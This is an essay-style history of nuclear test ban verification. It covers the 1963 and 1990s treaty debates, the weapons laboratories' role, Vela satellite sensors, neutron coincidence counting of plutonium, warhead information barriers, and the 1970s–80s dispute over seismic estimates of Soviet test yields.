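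A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start the fusion reactions, and the fission produces most of the lasting fallout. Teller and Lawrence spoke of a bomb that was 95% clean. As Richards and Zavales explain, such a bomb needed a very high yield relative to its fission trigger and had to explode very high in the atmosphere. Herbert York, then Livermore's director, calculated in letters of 1956 and 1957 that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, according to the *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the bomb's designers. The clean designs due for testing in 1958 were much too big for the missiles then planned. There were still no clean bombs when DeWitt wrote, 26 years after the meeting.

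### The 1963 hearings

The Limited Test Ban Treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, whose Foreign Relations Committee heard from the directors of both design laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which supported the treaty and sent two witnesses, described the testimony in *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963). Teller and John Foster, the director of Livermore, opposed the treaty. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it, as did York and Harold Brown, who had both run Livermore before Foster. Supporting it may have been easier for York and Brown because they no longer depended on the laboratory, but Bradbury did so while still running Los Alamos.

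The opponents gave four technical reasons for continuing to test in the atmosphere.

| What opponents wanted tests for | Reply from McNamara and the scientists who supported the treaty |
|---|---|
| Bombs of very high yield | The United States could have developed them in the 1950s and had repeatedly decided not to. Smaller weapons destroyed more targets for the same resources. |
| Checking that missile silos would survive an attack | Cautious design, wide spacing and large numbers of missiles made up for the uncertainty. |
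| Missile defence | The hard problems were radar, computing and telling decoys from warheads. Designers could develop the defensive warheads underground. |
| Checking that American warheads could get past Soviet defences | Underground tests could show the effects of radiation, though not fully those of blast. No American test could show what the Soviet defences would be like. |

Teller told the senators that the Soviets could leave the treaty in a day, set off 100 or 500 explosions the next week to prove a missile defence, and win the world if the defence worked. George Kistiakowsky, a former science adviser to Eisenhower, pointed out that developing a typical weapon system took three to eight years, so an immediate American response was less urgent than Teller made it sound. Teller's knowledge of warheads was hard to match, but several technical witnesses noted that he had worked on bombs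 and not on systems such as missile defences, which also depend on radar.

### What the safeguards bought

The Joint Chiefs consulted the laboratories, among others, before giving their view in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* of 12 August 1963. The Chiefs thought that the Soviets were ahead in very large weapons and that the treaty would prevent the United States from catching up, while the Soviets could probably use underground tests to catch up in small ones. They accepted the treaty because it might slow the spread of nuclear weapons and deepen the split between Moscow and China. They also asked for four "safeguards": a continuing programme of underground tests, modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better monitoring.

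Kennedy promised all four in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 10 September. The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Many senators had supported it reluctantly, so it is hard to tell whether a smaller promise would have been enough.

The Chiefs' criteria required underground tests to serve as many of the purposes of unrestricted testing as feasible, at a pace that used the laboratories' full capacity. The government was to expand that capacity if it was too small. It also had to be able to test existing weapons in the atmosphere within about two months of a decision, and to test weapons' effects within about six.

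The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a closed hearing that October, shows what this would cost. The AEC raised that year's operating budget for weapons by $94.6 million, or about 14%, to $783 million. It also asked for $17.9 million for twelve construction projects. Almost half of the construction money was to go to Livermore, whose director had opposed the treaty, including $5.9 million for a radiochemistry building and $255,000 for a larger cafeteria. Committee member Craig Hosmer thought the safeguards would eventually require about $1 billion in capital spending and $250 million a year.

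A treaty meant to restrain testing thus committed the government to more tests underground and to stronger laboratories.

### Carter's shrinking ban

Carter wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, and in 1978 his officials spent much of their time on whether American weapons would stay reliable without them. At a White House meeting on 2 May, General David Jones said the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban because they doubted that the United States could monitor it and because the laboratory directors had said they could not maintain enough confidence in the weapons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, Jones acknowledged that the directors had been commenting on a permanent treaty. The officials at the meeting were discussing a temporary one, which the British had proposed. The Chiefs and the Energy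 Department, which now owned the laboratories, wanted the treaty to allow tests of three to five kilotons.

On 20 May Carter decided to seek a five-year ban and ruled out tests of a kiloton or more. At a meeting on 12 June, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger argued that, without such tests, the laboratories' ability to keep their skills would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five (Office of the Historian, *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*). The government then moved towards three years, citing confidence in the safety and reliability of the weapons (Office of the Historian, *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*).

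In July 1978, Schlesinger passed on the laboratory directors' comments in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President's Assistant* (Schlesinger, 1978). The directors said a three-year ban was better because it would delay the loss of design skills, though good people would be hard to keep even for that long. They thought the chance of a defect in an important weapon was low.

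Harold Agnew, Bradbury's successor at Los Alamos, had been franker in an April letter to a congressman, quoted in FAS's *Public Interest Report* (1978). He expected that the laboratories could maintain the existing weapons for at least ten years if they had enough money, materials and non-nuclear testing. He thought secret Soviet tests below five or ten kilotons would have little military importance. The most significant reason to keep testing, in his view, was to preserve the ability to design and develop weapons.

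The Joint Chiefs therefore took the reliability argument to the president, although Agnew himself gave more weight to keeping his designers. His concern was not purely self-interested, since the country might have needed them if Moscow had broken the treaty. But that concern was an argument against any effective ban, however good the monitoring.

That summer Schlesinger took Agnew and Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, to see Carter. Agnew later said, "We influenced Carter with facts," and claimed that Carter had dropped a plan to introduce the treaty. DeWitt also thinks the meeting stopped progress. Agnew probably overstated the meeting's effect. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, also blames worsening relations with Moscow and opposition from the Joint Chiefs and Congress. The proposed treaty had already shrunk from a permanent ban to a three-year one, at least partly because of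 concerns the laboratories had raised.

Bradbury took the opposite view, telling FAS that the laboratories could ensure reliability by other means. In August he and two other experienced weapons scientists, Carson Mark and Richard Garwin, wrote to Carter making the same argument.

### Reliability without explosions

In 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore to let Ray Kidder, one of its physicists, study whether keeping weapons reliable required nuclear tests. Batzel agreed, but he also had George Miller, who ran the laboratory's defence work, prepare a separate report. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) found that a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that a nuclear test had revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases. Two recent warheads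 had produced lower yields than experienced designers predicted, and nobody could explain why.

Kidder concluded that most of the trouble came from weapons that had entered service without thorough testing, and that the laboratories could avoid it by making new copies of proven designs. Miller and colleagues answered that no weapon was ever thoroughly tested and that exact copies were impossible, because materials change and suppliers go out of business.

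DeWitt had already asked why anyone would design weapons so sensitive to small changes, and his answer was that the laboratories had never seriously expected to stop testing. The Livermore report partly supports him. The Defense Department did not make durability and ease of copying formal goals until 1982, and even then gave them no priority over other requirements. Miller and colleagues also conceded that engineers had fixed most problems without a nuclear test, but credited this to judgement gained from testing. They expected that judgement to begin fading in as little as three to five years after a ban, whatever the government did to prepare.

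This prediction could be checked after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The Clinton administration offered the laboratories the Stockpile Stewardship Program as a replacement for testing. Scientists in the program take apart and inspect weapons from the stockpile, study their materials and parts in experiments without a nuclear explosion, and simulate the rest on supercomputers. By the late 1990s the program cost more than $4 billion a year.

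In 1995 officials still disagreed about whether a comprehensive treaty should allow very small tests. The government asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with access to secret information, to examine the question. JASON reported that the country could have high confidence in its existing weapons and that a few years of tests below 500 tons would add little. On 11 August Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He said the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the weapons.

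He attached new safeguards, which the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* traces back to those of 1963. They included the stewardship programme, strong laboratories and the ability to resume testing. If the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a critical type of weapon, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty. The laboratories would supply much of the evidence for that judgement.

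Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Burr describes the laboratories' support for it as lukewarm at best. The laboratories kept the stewardship programme despite the treaty's defeat. For at least its first 25 years, the annual review of the weapons found no need for a nuclear test, although nobody can completely rule out a hidden defect without one. Livermore's 1987 forecast therefore looks too pessimistic, though Livermore could hardly have expected so much money or such powerful computers.

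### Sensors for Vela

The laboratories' knowledge of bombs was more directly useful for monitoring, because their designers already knew what radiation a bomb produced. In 1959 the AEC asked its weapons laboratories to study how satellites could detect nuclear explosions in space. Los Alamos built the X-ray, gamma-ray and neutron detectors for the Vela satellites, and Sandia built the logic circuits, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). The first two satellites orbited about 60,000 miles up, on opposite sides of the Earth. A nuclear explosion produces all three kinds of radiation, so comparing the detectors' readings helped rule out natural sources such as the Sun.

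From 1967 the satellites could also detect explosions in the atmosphere. Sandia supplied light sensors called bhangmeters, which American scientists had used at their own tests. A nuclear fireball flashes, dims as the shock wave around it blocks the light, and then brightens again. The time between the two peaks gives an estimate of the yield.

On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans. Many scientists at the weapons laboratories thought it was a nuclear test. A White House panel under Jack Ruina, the former head of ARPA, concluded that it probably was not, partly because the satellite's two bhangmeters disagreed about the brightness. The panel suggested that sunlight reflected from debris near the satellite might have caused the signal. The dispute has never been settled. The laboratories knew the instruments best, but the White House also had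 a stake in the answer because it did not want to accuse another country of testing.

Satellite systems remained a large part of the laboratories' monitoring work, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the Energy Department's 1997 budget for test ban research. The National Research Council lists $45.1 million for them and only $0.2 million for on-site inspection.

### Measuring plutonium in a closed container

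The IAEA also uses the word "safeguards", but to mean its checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. An inspector may have to check hundreds of sealed containers of plutonium. Opening them is dangerous, and chemical analysis of samples is slow. In 1966 Robert Keepin, a Los Alamos physicist who had worked at the IAEA, started a programme to measure the material from outside the containers.

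One of its most useful products was the neutron coincidence counter. All plutonium from reactors contains plutonium-240, which sometimes splits on its own. A gram of plutonium-240 undergoes about 470 of these fissions a second, each releasing about two neutrons at once. Neutrons pass easily through a steel container. Other processes in the material also release neutrons, but mostly one at a time, so the counter detects neutrons that arrive together.

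The inspector places the container inside a ring of polyethylene that holds tubes of helium-3 gas. The plastic slows the neutrons, and the gas produces an electrical pulse when it captures one. After each pulse, the electronics count any others in the next 64 millionths of a second or so. They count again for the same length of time about a thousandth of a second later, when any neutrons from the original fission will have gone. The second count therefore includes only chance overlaps, and subtracting it from the first leaves the pairs that came from the same fission.

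Two other isotopes, plutonium-238 and plutonium-242, also split in this way. After calibration with known samples, the counter therefore gives an effective mass:

m(eff) = 2.52 m(238) + m(240) + 1.68 m(242)

The inspector finds the proportions of the isotopes (f) from the gamma rays the material gives off, and then calculates the total:

total plutonium = m(eff) / (2.52 f(238) + f(240) + 1.68 f(242))

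If the effective mass is 60 grams and the denominator is 0.06, the container holds 1 kilogram of plutonium. In large pieces, neutrons cause further fissions that inflate the count, so the inspector has to correct for them. Uranium-235 rarely splits by itself, so measuring it requires a separate neutron source.

The IAEA had no comparable laboratory for developing such instruments. From 1977 a US assistance programme helped pay for equipment and training, and from 1980 new inspectors went to Los Alamos to practise on real nuclear material. This made the agency dependent on a national weapons laboratory. But Los Alamos published its methods, and other countries could test a counter against samples of known mass. They had no such way to check its claims about the reliability of American warheads.

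### Information barriers

Inspectors cannot simply use the counter on a warhead, because the mass and isotopes of the warhead's plutonium are secret. The same conflict between secrecy and verification arose in the CLOUD GAP trial in 1967. In the 1990s the laboratories began developing information barriers to address this conflict. An information barrier consists of sealed electronics between the detector and the inspector. The computer inside compares the measurements with agreed criteria, shows only whether the object passed, and keeps no record of the data.

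In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos, using a real plutonium component from a weapon. The system checked six properties, including whether the object contained plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was low enough for weapons, and whether the mass was above an agreed minimum. The visitors saw only red or green lights.

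An object that passes could still be a lump of weapons plutonium rather than a warhead. Sandia worked on another approach that compares an object's radiation with a stored pattern from a warhead. A match is stronger evidence, but the inspectors first need to know that the original warhead was real.

Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The host fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass whatever it measures. The host will not let the inspector take apart equipment that has measured a warhead. One solution is to build several identical systems and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home for examination. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on these problems together from 1996 to 2002, but they never put a system into use, and no arms treaty has yet required one.

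### Who could check the laboratories

Governments could not have designed an information barrier without people who knew what a warhead looks like to a detector. The Vela sensors also drew on knowledge from weapons work. But in seismology, university scientists did much of the work that made it possible to tell explosions from earthquakes, and they did not need to know how a bomb worked. The laboratories' monopoly on warhead knowledge resulted partly from secrecy. JASON could question the laboratories because its members had access to classified data, and four veterans of the weapons laboratories helped write its 1995 report.

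There is good evidence that the laboratories' stake affected their advice. DeWitt quotes Major General William Hoover, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programme, telling Congress that the programme was like a corporation with 35,000 employees and a "product line". Hoover wanted about 15% more research staff and more underground tests. When FAS's director visited both laboratories in 1978, the weapons scientists he asked saw little or no advantage in a treaty that would also stop the Soviet laboratories from testing. Yet the laboratories' own documents often contained facts that weakened their case, such as the low probability of a serious defect. Their bias shows more in how much risk they thought the country should accept than in false data.

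An article printed alongside DeWitt's defended the laboratories' role. The people who judge whether old weapons are reliable also design new ones, and they regularly learn from nuclear tests where their calculations are wrong. The article argued that without this discipline, others would have less reason to trust their judgement. This is an advantage of asking practitioners, but it also means that the experts on whether testing can stop have built their careers on testing.

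Rivalry helped with some questions, because each laboratory had the knowledge and the motive to find faults in the other's work. Agnew had a graph suggesting that a successful warhead design cost about three times as much at Livermore as at Los Alamos. Livermore's weapons chief replied that Los Alamos only looked better because it had started earlier. But the laboratories competed for the same weapons budget, and in 1978 both directors opposed the test ban that threatened it.

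Dissent from inside the laboratories was more useful on that question. DeWitt and Kidder both disagreed with Livermore's position while working there, and Bradbury spoke more freely about a complete ban after he retired. Kidder could do his study only because members of Congress asked for him by name and Batzel agreed to give him the classified records.

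## The dispute over Soviet test yields, 1974 to 1990

Soviet tests were easier for outsiders to study than American warheads, because seismometers worldwide detect large underground explosions and many stations publish their readings. When the US government accused the Soviet Union in the 1980s of exceeding an agreed limit on the size of its tests, seismologists could work out the yields themselves. Several concluded that the US government had misread the signals.

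### Choosing 150 kilotons

Nixon and Brezhnev had hoped to agree on strategic weapons at their Moscow summit in July 1974. When it became clear they could not, they settled for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kt, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The delegations had left the limit to the two leaders. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that he expected 100, 200 or 300 kt, because a limit that allowed one-megaton tests would have been hard to justify to other countries.

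On the American side, Fred Iklé, ACDA's director, recommended 75 kt. Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow, but Henry Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, point out that foreign stations could easily have monitored any of these limits. They think Washington preferred 150 kt because it would interfere least with American weapons development. That limit would also end the very large Soviet tests in the Arctic, which the United States could no longer match in Nevada without damaging buildings in Las Vegas.

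The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976, and the United States used the delay to test new warheads at two to seven times the permitted yield. A companion treaty applied the same limit to explosions for engineering purposes. Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

Carter wanted a complete ban and did not ask the Senate to approve the two treaties, but both countries said they would respect them. Without ratification, neither side had to give the other the data that the 1974 treaty required: geological information and the yields of two explosions for each distinct part of its test sites. The two governments did not exchange this data until June 1988. In the meantime, Americans who opposed ratification argued that nobody could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

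### From magnitude to yield

As GNOME had shown, a formula for converting magnitude into yield is reliable only for sites with similar geology. Alongside the 1981 formula for Nevada, Richards and Zavales give one published in 1992 for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose the Soviets set off a bomb of exactly 150 kt, the largest the treaty allowed. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so the magnitude is

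m = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 ≈ 6.08

An analyst who knows only the Nevada formula would then calculate

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.67, so Y ≈ 470 kt

A bomb at the legal limit would produce a magnitude of about 5.68 in Nevada, but about 0.4 higher at the Soviet test site. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula directly to the Soviet magnitude would estimate a yield three times the limit. Analysts therefore first subtract 0.4, an adjustment seismologists call the bias correction. An error of only 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a third.

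The difference comes mainly from the rock far below the bomb. The movement of the Pacific and North American plates is still deforming the region where Nevada lies. The upper mantle there is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P-waves passing through. Kazakhstan is geologically old and stable, and the cold, solid rock beneath it transmits the waves well. The American formula also relied on French tests in the Sahara, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment the mantle there probably weakens P-waves too. Adding the French data therefore did not reveal the problem.

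The 1965 underground test LONGSHOT, in the Aleutian Islands, had been a clear warning. Its yield was 80 kt, but the Nevada formula gave 300 kt. The same difference between Semipalatinsk and Nevada would have made the magnitude limit that Washington proposed in 1960 about four times stricter, in kilotons, at Semipalatinsk. A limit in kilotons treats both countries equally, but it requires them to agree on how to convert magnitude to yield.

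### A correction of 0.2

AFTAC started reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kt as soon as the limit took effect. The Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which denied any violation. In 1977 AFTAC's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

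Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 and say the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. Jack Evernden was a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Gerald Marsh a defence analyst at Argonne, a government laboratory. Evernden and John Filson demonstrated the bias in 1971. The early studies came from inside the Defense Department, which cleared them for publication, and in 1977 Evernden wrote a long report on the bias for ACDA. The government therefore already had the information its critics later used against it.

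The following table uses the two formulas above to show how much the choice of correction matters. It does not reproduce AFTAC's estimates, because the constants in the official formula were secret.

| Correction subtracted from the Soviet magnitude | Where the figure comes from | Estimated yield of a Soviet test of exactly 150 kt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nevada formula alone | about 470 kt |
| 0.2 | US government, 1977 | about 265 kt |
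| 0.35 | Lynn Sykes and colleagues | about 170 kt |
| 0.4 | difference between the two formulas | 150 kt |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk | about 130 kt |

The government used yield estimates both to judge treaty compliance and to assess Soviet weapons. Guessing high can be sensible in military planning, since underestimating an enemy's warheads may be the more dangerous mistake, but in judging compliance it leads to false accusations.

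### "Likely" violations

The Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that the Soviets had probably broken the 150 kt limit. It had two seismic arguments. The first was that several explosions at Semipalatinsk had much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kt. The second was that the largest magnitudes there had risen from 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after the treaty took effect, so if the Soviets had been testing at the limit in 1976, the later tests must have exceeded it.

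The bias explained most of the first observation. The second argument depended on the assumption that the Soviets had immediately begun testing up to the treaty's limit. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the tests at Semipalatinsk had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviets might have moved their larger tests there from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

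Scientific panels advising the government kept recommending a larger correction, and officials increased it several times. They had apparently just done so when Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, testified to a House committee in May 1986. But in March 1987 Reagan again reported a "likely violation". In June 1988 William Burns, the director of ACDA, told Congress that the United States could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". His reasoning was faulty, because being unable to rule out a violation does not make one likely.

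### Checking the correction

The critics could test the correction without knowing the yield of any Soviet bomb. Surface waves of the kind used for Ms bypass most of the hot rock under Nevada, so one formula works for explosions in hard rock almost anywhere. Evernden and Marsh used

log Y = 0.762 Ms − 1

They applied it to 33 Soviet explosions whose magnitudes Sykes and Ines Cifuentes had recalculated at Columbia. The P-wave formula for Nevada gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. After 0.2 was subtracted from the P-wave magnitudes, the two estimates still clearly disagreed. Subtracting 0.35 made them agree for Novaya Zemlya, and 0.45 worked better for Semipalatinsk.

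A possible objection to this method was that an explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which alters the surface waves and could make a bomb look smaller than it was. Evernden and Marsh replied that seismologists had found no evidence of this in the large tests after 1976. They also had a check that did not use surface waves. Hot rock slows P-waves as well as weakening them, and Soviet bulletins had for decades listed when waves from distant events reached a station at Semipalatinsk. Those arrival times implied a correction of 0.45, with an uncertainty of 0.02.

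American intelligence on Soviet missiles provided another check. The CIA thought that the warheads the Soviets had introduced in the mid-1970s had yields of 300 to 600 kt. With a correction of 0.2, the five largest tests at Novaya Zemlya in the relevant magnitude range came out at 600 to 800 kt, which matched no known Soviet warhead. With a correction of 0.35, they came out at 400 to 500 kt. This argument is weaker than the seismic evidence because it assumes that the Soviets tested the warheads at full yield, but it supports the same conclusion.

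The critics' figures did not completely clear the Soviets. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kt for the largest tests after 1978. They suspected that small errors in the formula or unusual rock explained the excess, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kt instead of 150. Livermore's internal documents gave their view some support, as they also reported no evidence of cheating. Livermore had opposed a complete test ban, so it had little reason to defend the Soviet record.

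Two of the critics, Evernden and Marsh, worked for the government, and ARPA had paid for much of the university research. The critics could disagree with the official figures in public because the earthquake bulletins were open to everyone and the government had published the yields of enough American tests to calibrate a formula.

### The case for caution

The government's best argument was that it had never calibrated a Soviet site. Every estimate of the correction before 1988 was indirect, and an error in it would skew all the yield estimates in the same direction. If the true bias had been 0.2 magnitude units and Washington had subtracted 0.4, Soviet tests of around 265 kt would have appeared to respect the limit. The Soviets could have exploited such an error for years if they had known of it. Officials also had reason to distrust any calibration data the Soviets supplied, because the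 1974 treaty gave the Americans no way to confirm the yields.

Their argument was weaker when they treated random error in the same way. The official estimate was that seismic methods were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150 kt explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kt. Robert Barker, who led the American side in the testing talks, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might actually have been as large as 300 kt. The Defense Department added in a statement that tests of 300 to 450 kt would have real military value, because most Soviet intercontinental missiles by then carried warheads of about 500 kt.

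Barker's range reasonably describes the uncertainty about a single test, but a country planning to cheat cannot control the random error in each measurement. A 300 kt bomb has one chance in forty of measuring 150 kt or less. A 200 kt bomb has about one chance in five, but the chance that three such bombs would all measure within the limit is below 1%. About half of all tests at exactly 150 kt will measure above the limit, so a few high readings are not evidence of cheating.

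The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor-of-two uncertainty for roughly this reason. They thought the United States would notice a sustained programme of large tests, and that a single undetected one would gain the Soviets little. The Reagan administration made a political choice to seek more certainty from the same instruments, as it had not discovered a new technical weakness.

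### Three stations in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's test site. On 9 July a team from three American universities started the first one in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the Council told reporters in Moscow that he hoped to prove such stations were possible (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1986).

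*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes how the group first used portable instruments to find quiet sites. By November builders had finished three permanent sites in granite hills, with boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep. Soviet staff would run the stations while American scientists visited, and the team planned three matching stations in Nevada and California. The MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and other private donors paid for most of the American share.

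The scientists wanted to measure background noise and find out how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which would help with the bias correction. They could not record any nuclear tests at first, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. But Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of known size, and a station 255 km away clearly recorded one of only 0.01 kt (ten tons).

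The stations were probably more important as a political precedent. Before 1986, American officials could say that Moscow would never allow such instruments on its territory, although it had accepted an American proposal for a station at Obninsk in 1979. Washington abandoned that plan because of the export restrictions it imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected this, even though Barker was telling the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" from Soviet territory. In 1988 a consortium of American universities agreed with the Academy on a larger network.

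### Congress asks for its own assessment

Three congressional committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study the question. Its advisory panel included Sykes and Richards, but also scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and William Colby, a former CIA director. Robert Zavadil, who ran AFTAC's evaluation division, took part in the workshops. Congress could therefore hear from the people who produced the official estimates without relying on the administration to interpret them.

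The Office's report of May 1988 found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have exceeded 150 kt, depending on the correction. The same method made about as many American tests appear to exceed 150 kt. Sykes and colleagues calculated the yields of the six largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986, using a correction of 0.35. P-waves alone gave an average of 153 kt, and adding surface waves where they had the data lowered it to 150 kt. These results are what one would expect from a country testing up to the 150 kt limit.

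The report also explained how to reduce the random error. Seismologists could combine P-waves with surface waves and with Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and avoid the hot mantle. If several methods have independent errors and each is accurate to a factor K, then using Z of them gives a combined factor of

F = K^(1/√Z)

Three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two would together be accurate to a factor of about 1.5. Combining them does not remove an error they share, such as the wrong bias correction, so the test site still needs calibration.

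| Method | Range that contains 95% of measurements |
|---|---|
| P-waves from outside the Soviet Union, official figure | a factor of 2 |
| Combined seismic methods, Soviet site not calibrated | a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Combined seismic methods, Soviet site calibrated | a factor of 1.3 |
| On-site measurement by cable, above 50 kt | a factor of 1.3 |

At a House hearing that June, administration witnesses called the study "flawed". The committee asked for technical evidence and received none. Its chairman then took the unusual step of adding a foreword to the published transcript to complain about unsupported charges. The lack of a technical response counts in the study's favour, although the administration could have had secret evidence it did not want to publish. This account also comes from people who were not neutral: Gregory van der Vink, who had directed the study, and Christopher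 Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council.

### Measuring a bomb with a cable

The administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave expands, it crushes and short-circuits the cable, and recorders at the surface measure how quickly the working length shrinks. A bigger bomb produces a faster shock wave. The method does not depend on the mantle, and it reveals less about the weapon's design than a chemical analysis of the debris would.

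The method still requires accurate knowledge of the hole and the surrounding rock. For a bomb near 150 kt, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kt, because the yield varies roughly with the cube of the distance. The estimate also depends on which part of the recording analysts use. For PILEDRIVER, a 62 kt American test in granite, one stretch gave an average of 110 kt and a narrower one gave 60 kt. Analysts knew which to use because they had experience with that type of rock. In 1986 the administration used four trials in Nevada to predict that the method would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites.

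CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets foreign engineers prepare for it, so it cannot detect a secret one. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials liked this limitation because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete ban. His account supports the critics' suspicion about motives, but it does not show that CORRTEX was a bad way to check a 150 kt limit. A Soviet official told Paine that Moscow accepted CORRTEX because it did not want to offend Washington while seeking other arms agreements.

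### The Joint Verification Experiment

In August and September 1988, each country set off one nuclear explosion at its own site while scientists from the other measured it. According to the Washington Post, CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kt, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kt. The State Department said the test was within the limit, and it may well have been, since a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 can easily give 160 kt for a 140 kt explosion. American officials were now relying on the same argument about measurement error that seismologists had made in defense of Soviet tests.

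The explosion at Semipalatinsk on 14 September let seismologists test their methods against an on-site measurement. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used calibration curves from before the experiment and obtained a yield of 113 kt from body and surface waves. The White House drew a different lesson, saying in a statement that day that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" and should allow the Soviets to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

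Better evidence for the seismic methods came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many older tests. Ringdal (1989) began comparing these yields with records of Lg waves from NORSAR, the seismic array in Norway. Van der Vink and Paine could check only four recent explosions, but for those the seismic estimates were within 30% of the published yields, although the signals had crossed thousands of kilometres. The US government also had the yields of five other past tests, which the Soviet government had supplied in confidence. It refused to release them, even though the Soviets had reportedly agreed.

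### The 1990 protocol

The new verification protocol provided for both on-site measurement and seismic monitoring, with seismic monitoring allowed for every test with a planned yield above 50 kt, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Center credits the joint experiment with making ratification possible. The experiment did help, because it showed each country that foreign teams could work at its test site. But the Bush administration had already softened its language that February, when it said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had been too large.

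The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990. Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification had mostly been an excuse for the delay, since the agencies that judged whether a treaty was verifiable also wanted to keep testing. Their argument fits the Defense Department's testimony better than it fits Livermore, which also wanted to keep testing but found no evidence of cheating. The administration also made clear that it would not consider tighter limits until the new rules had been in use for some time. The treaties came into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the Americans never measured a Soviet explosion under the protocol.

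## The Group of Scientific Experts and the global monitoring network

The people who argued over Soviet yields were mostly American or Soviet. Governments without nuclear weapons had few ways to judge the argument, and some wanted a test ban enough to build their own expertise. Console's *The GSE Story* lists a Swedish working paper of March 1976 on how countries could monitor a ban together. On 22 July that year, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which met until August 1996. For most of those twenty years, nobody was negotiating a treaty that could use its work.

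### A technical mandate

The conference asked the group to consider international measures for detecting and identifying seismic events. According to the group's third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), thirty countries were by then taking part, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and India, with China as an observer. France, which was still testing in the Pacific, was not among them.

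*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Frode Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes the group from the inside. Individual experts wrote papers, and Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, worked them into reports. Every delegation had to accept the main text, but individual countries could put their own studies in appendices that did not commit the others.

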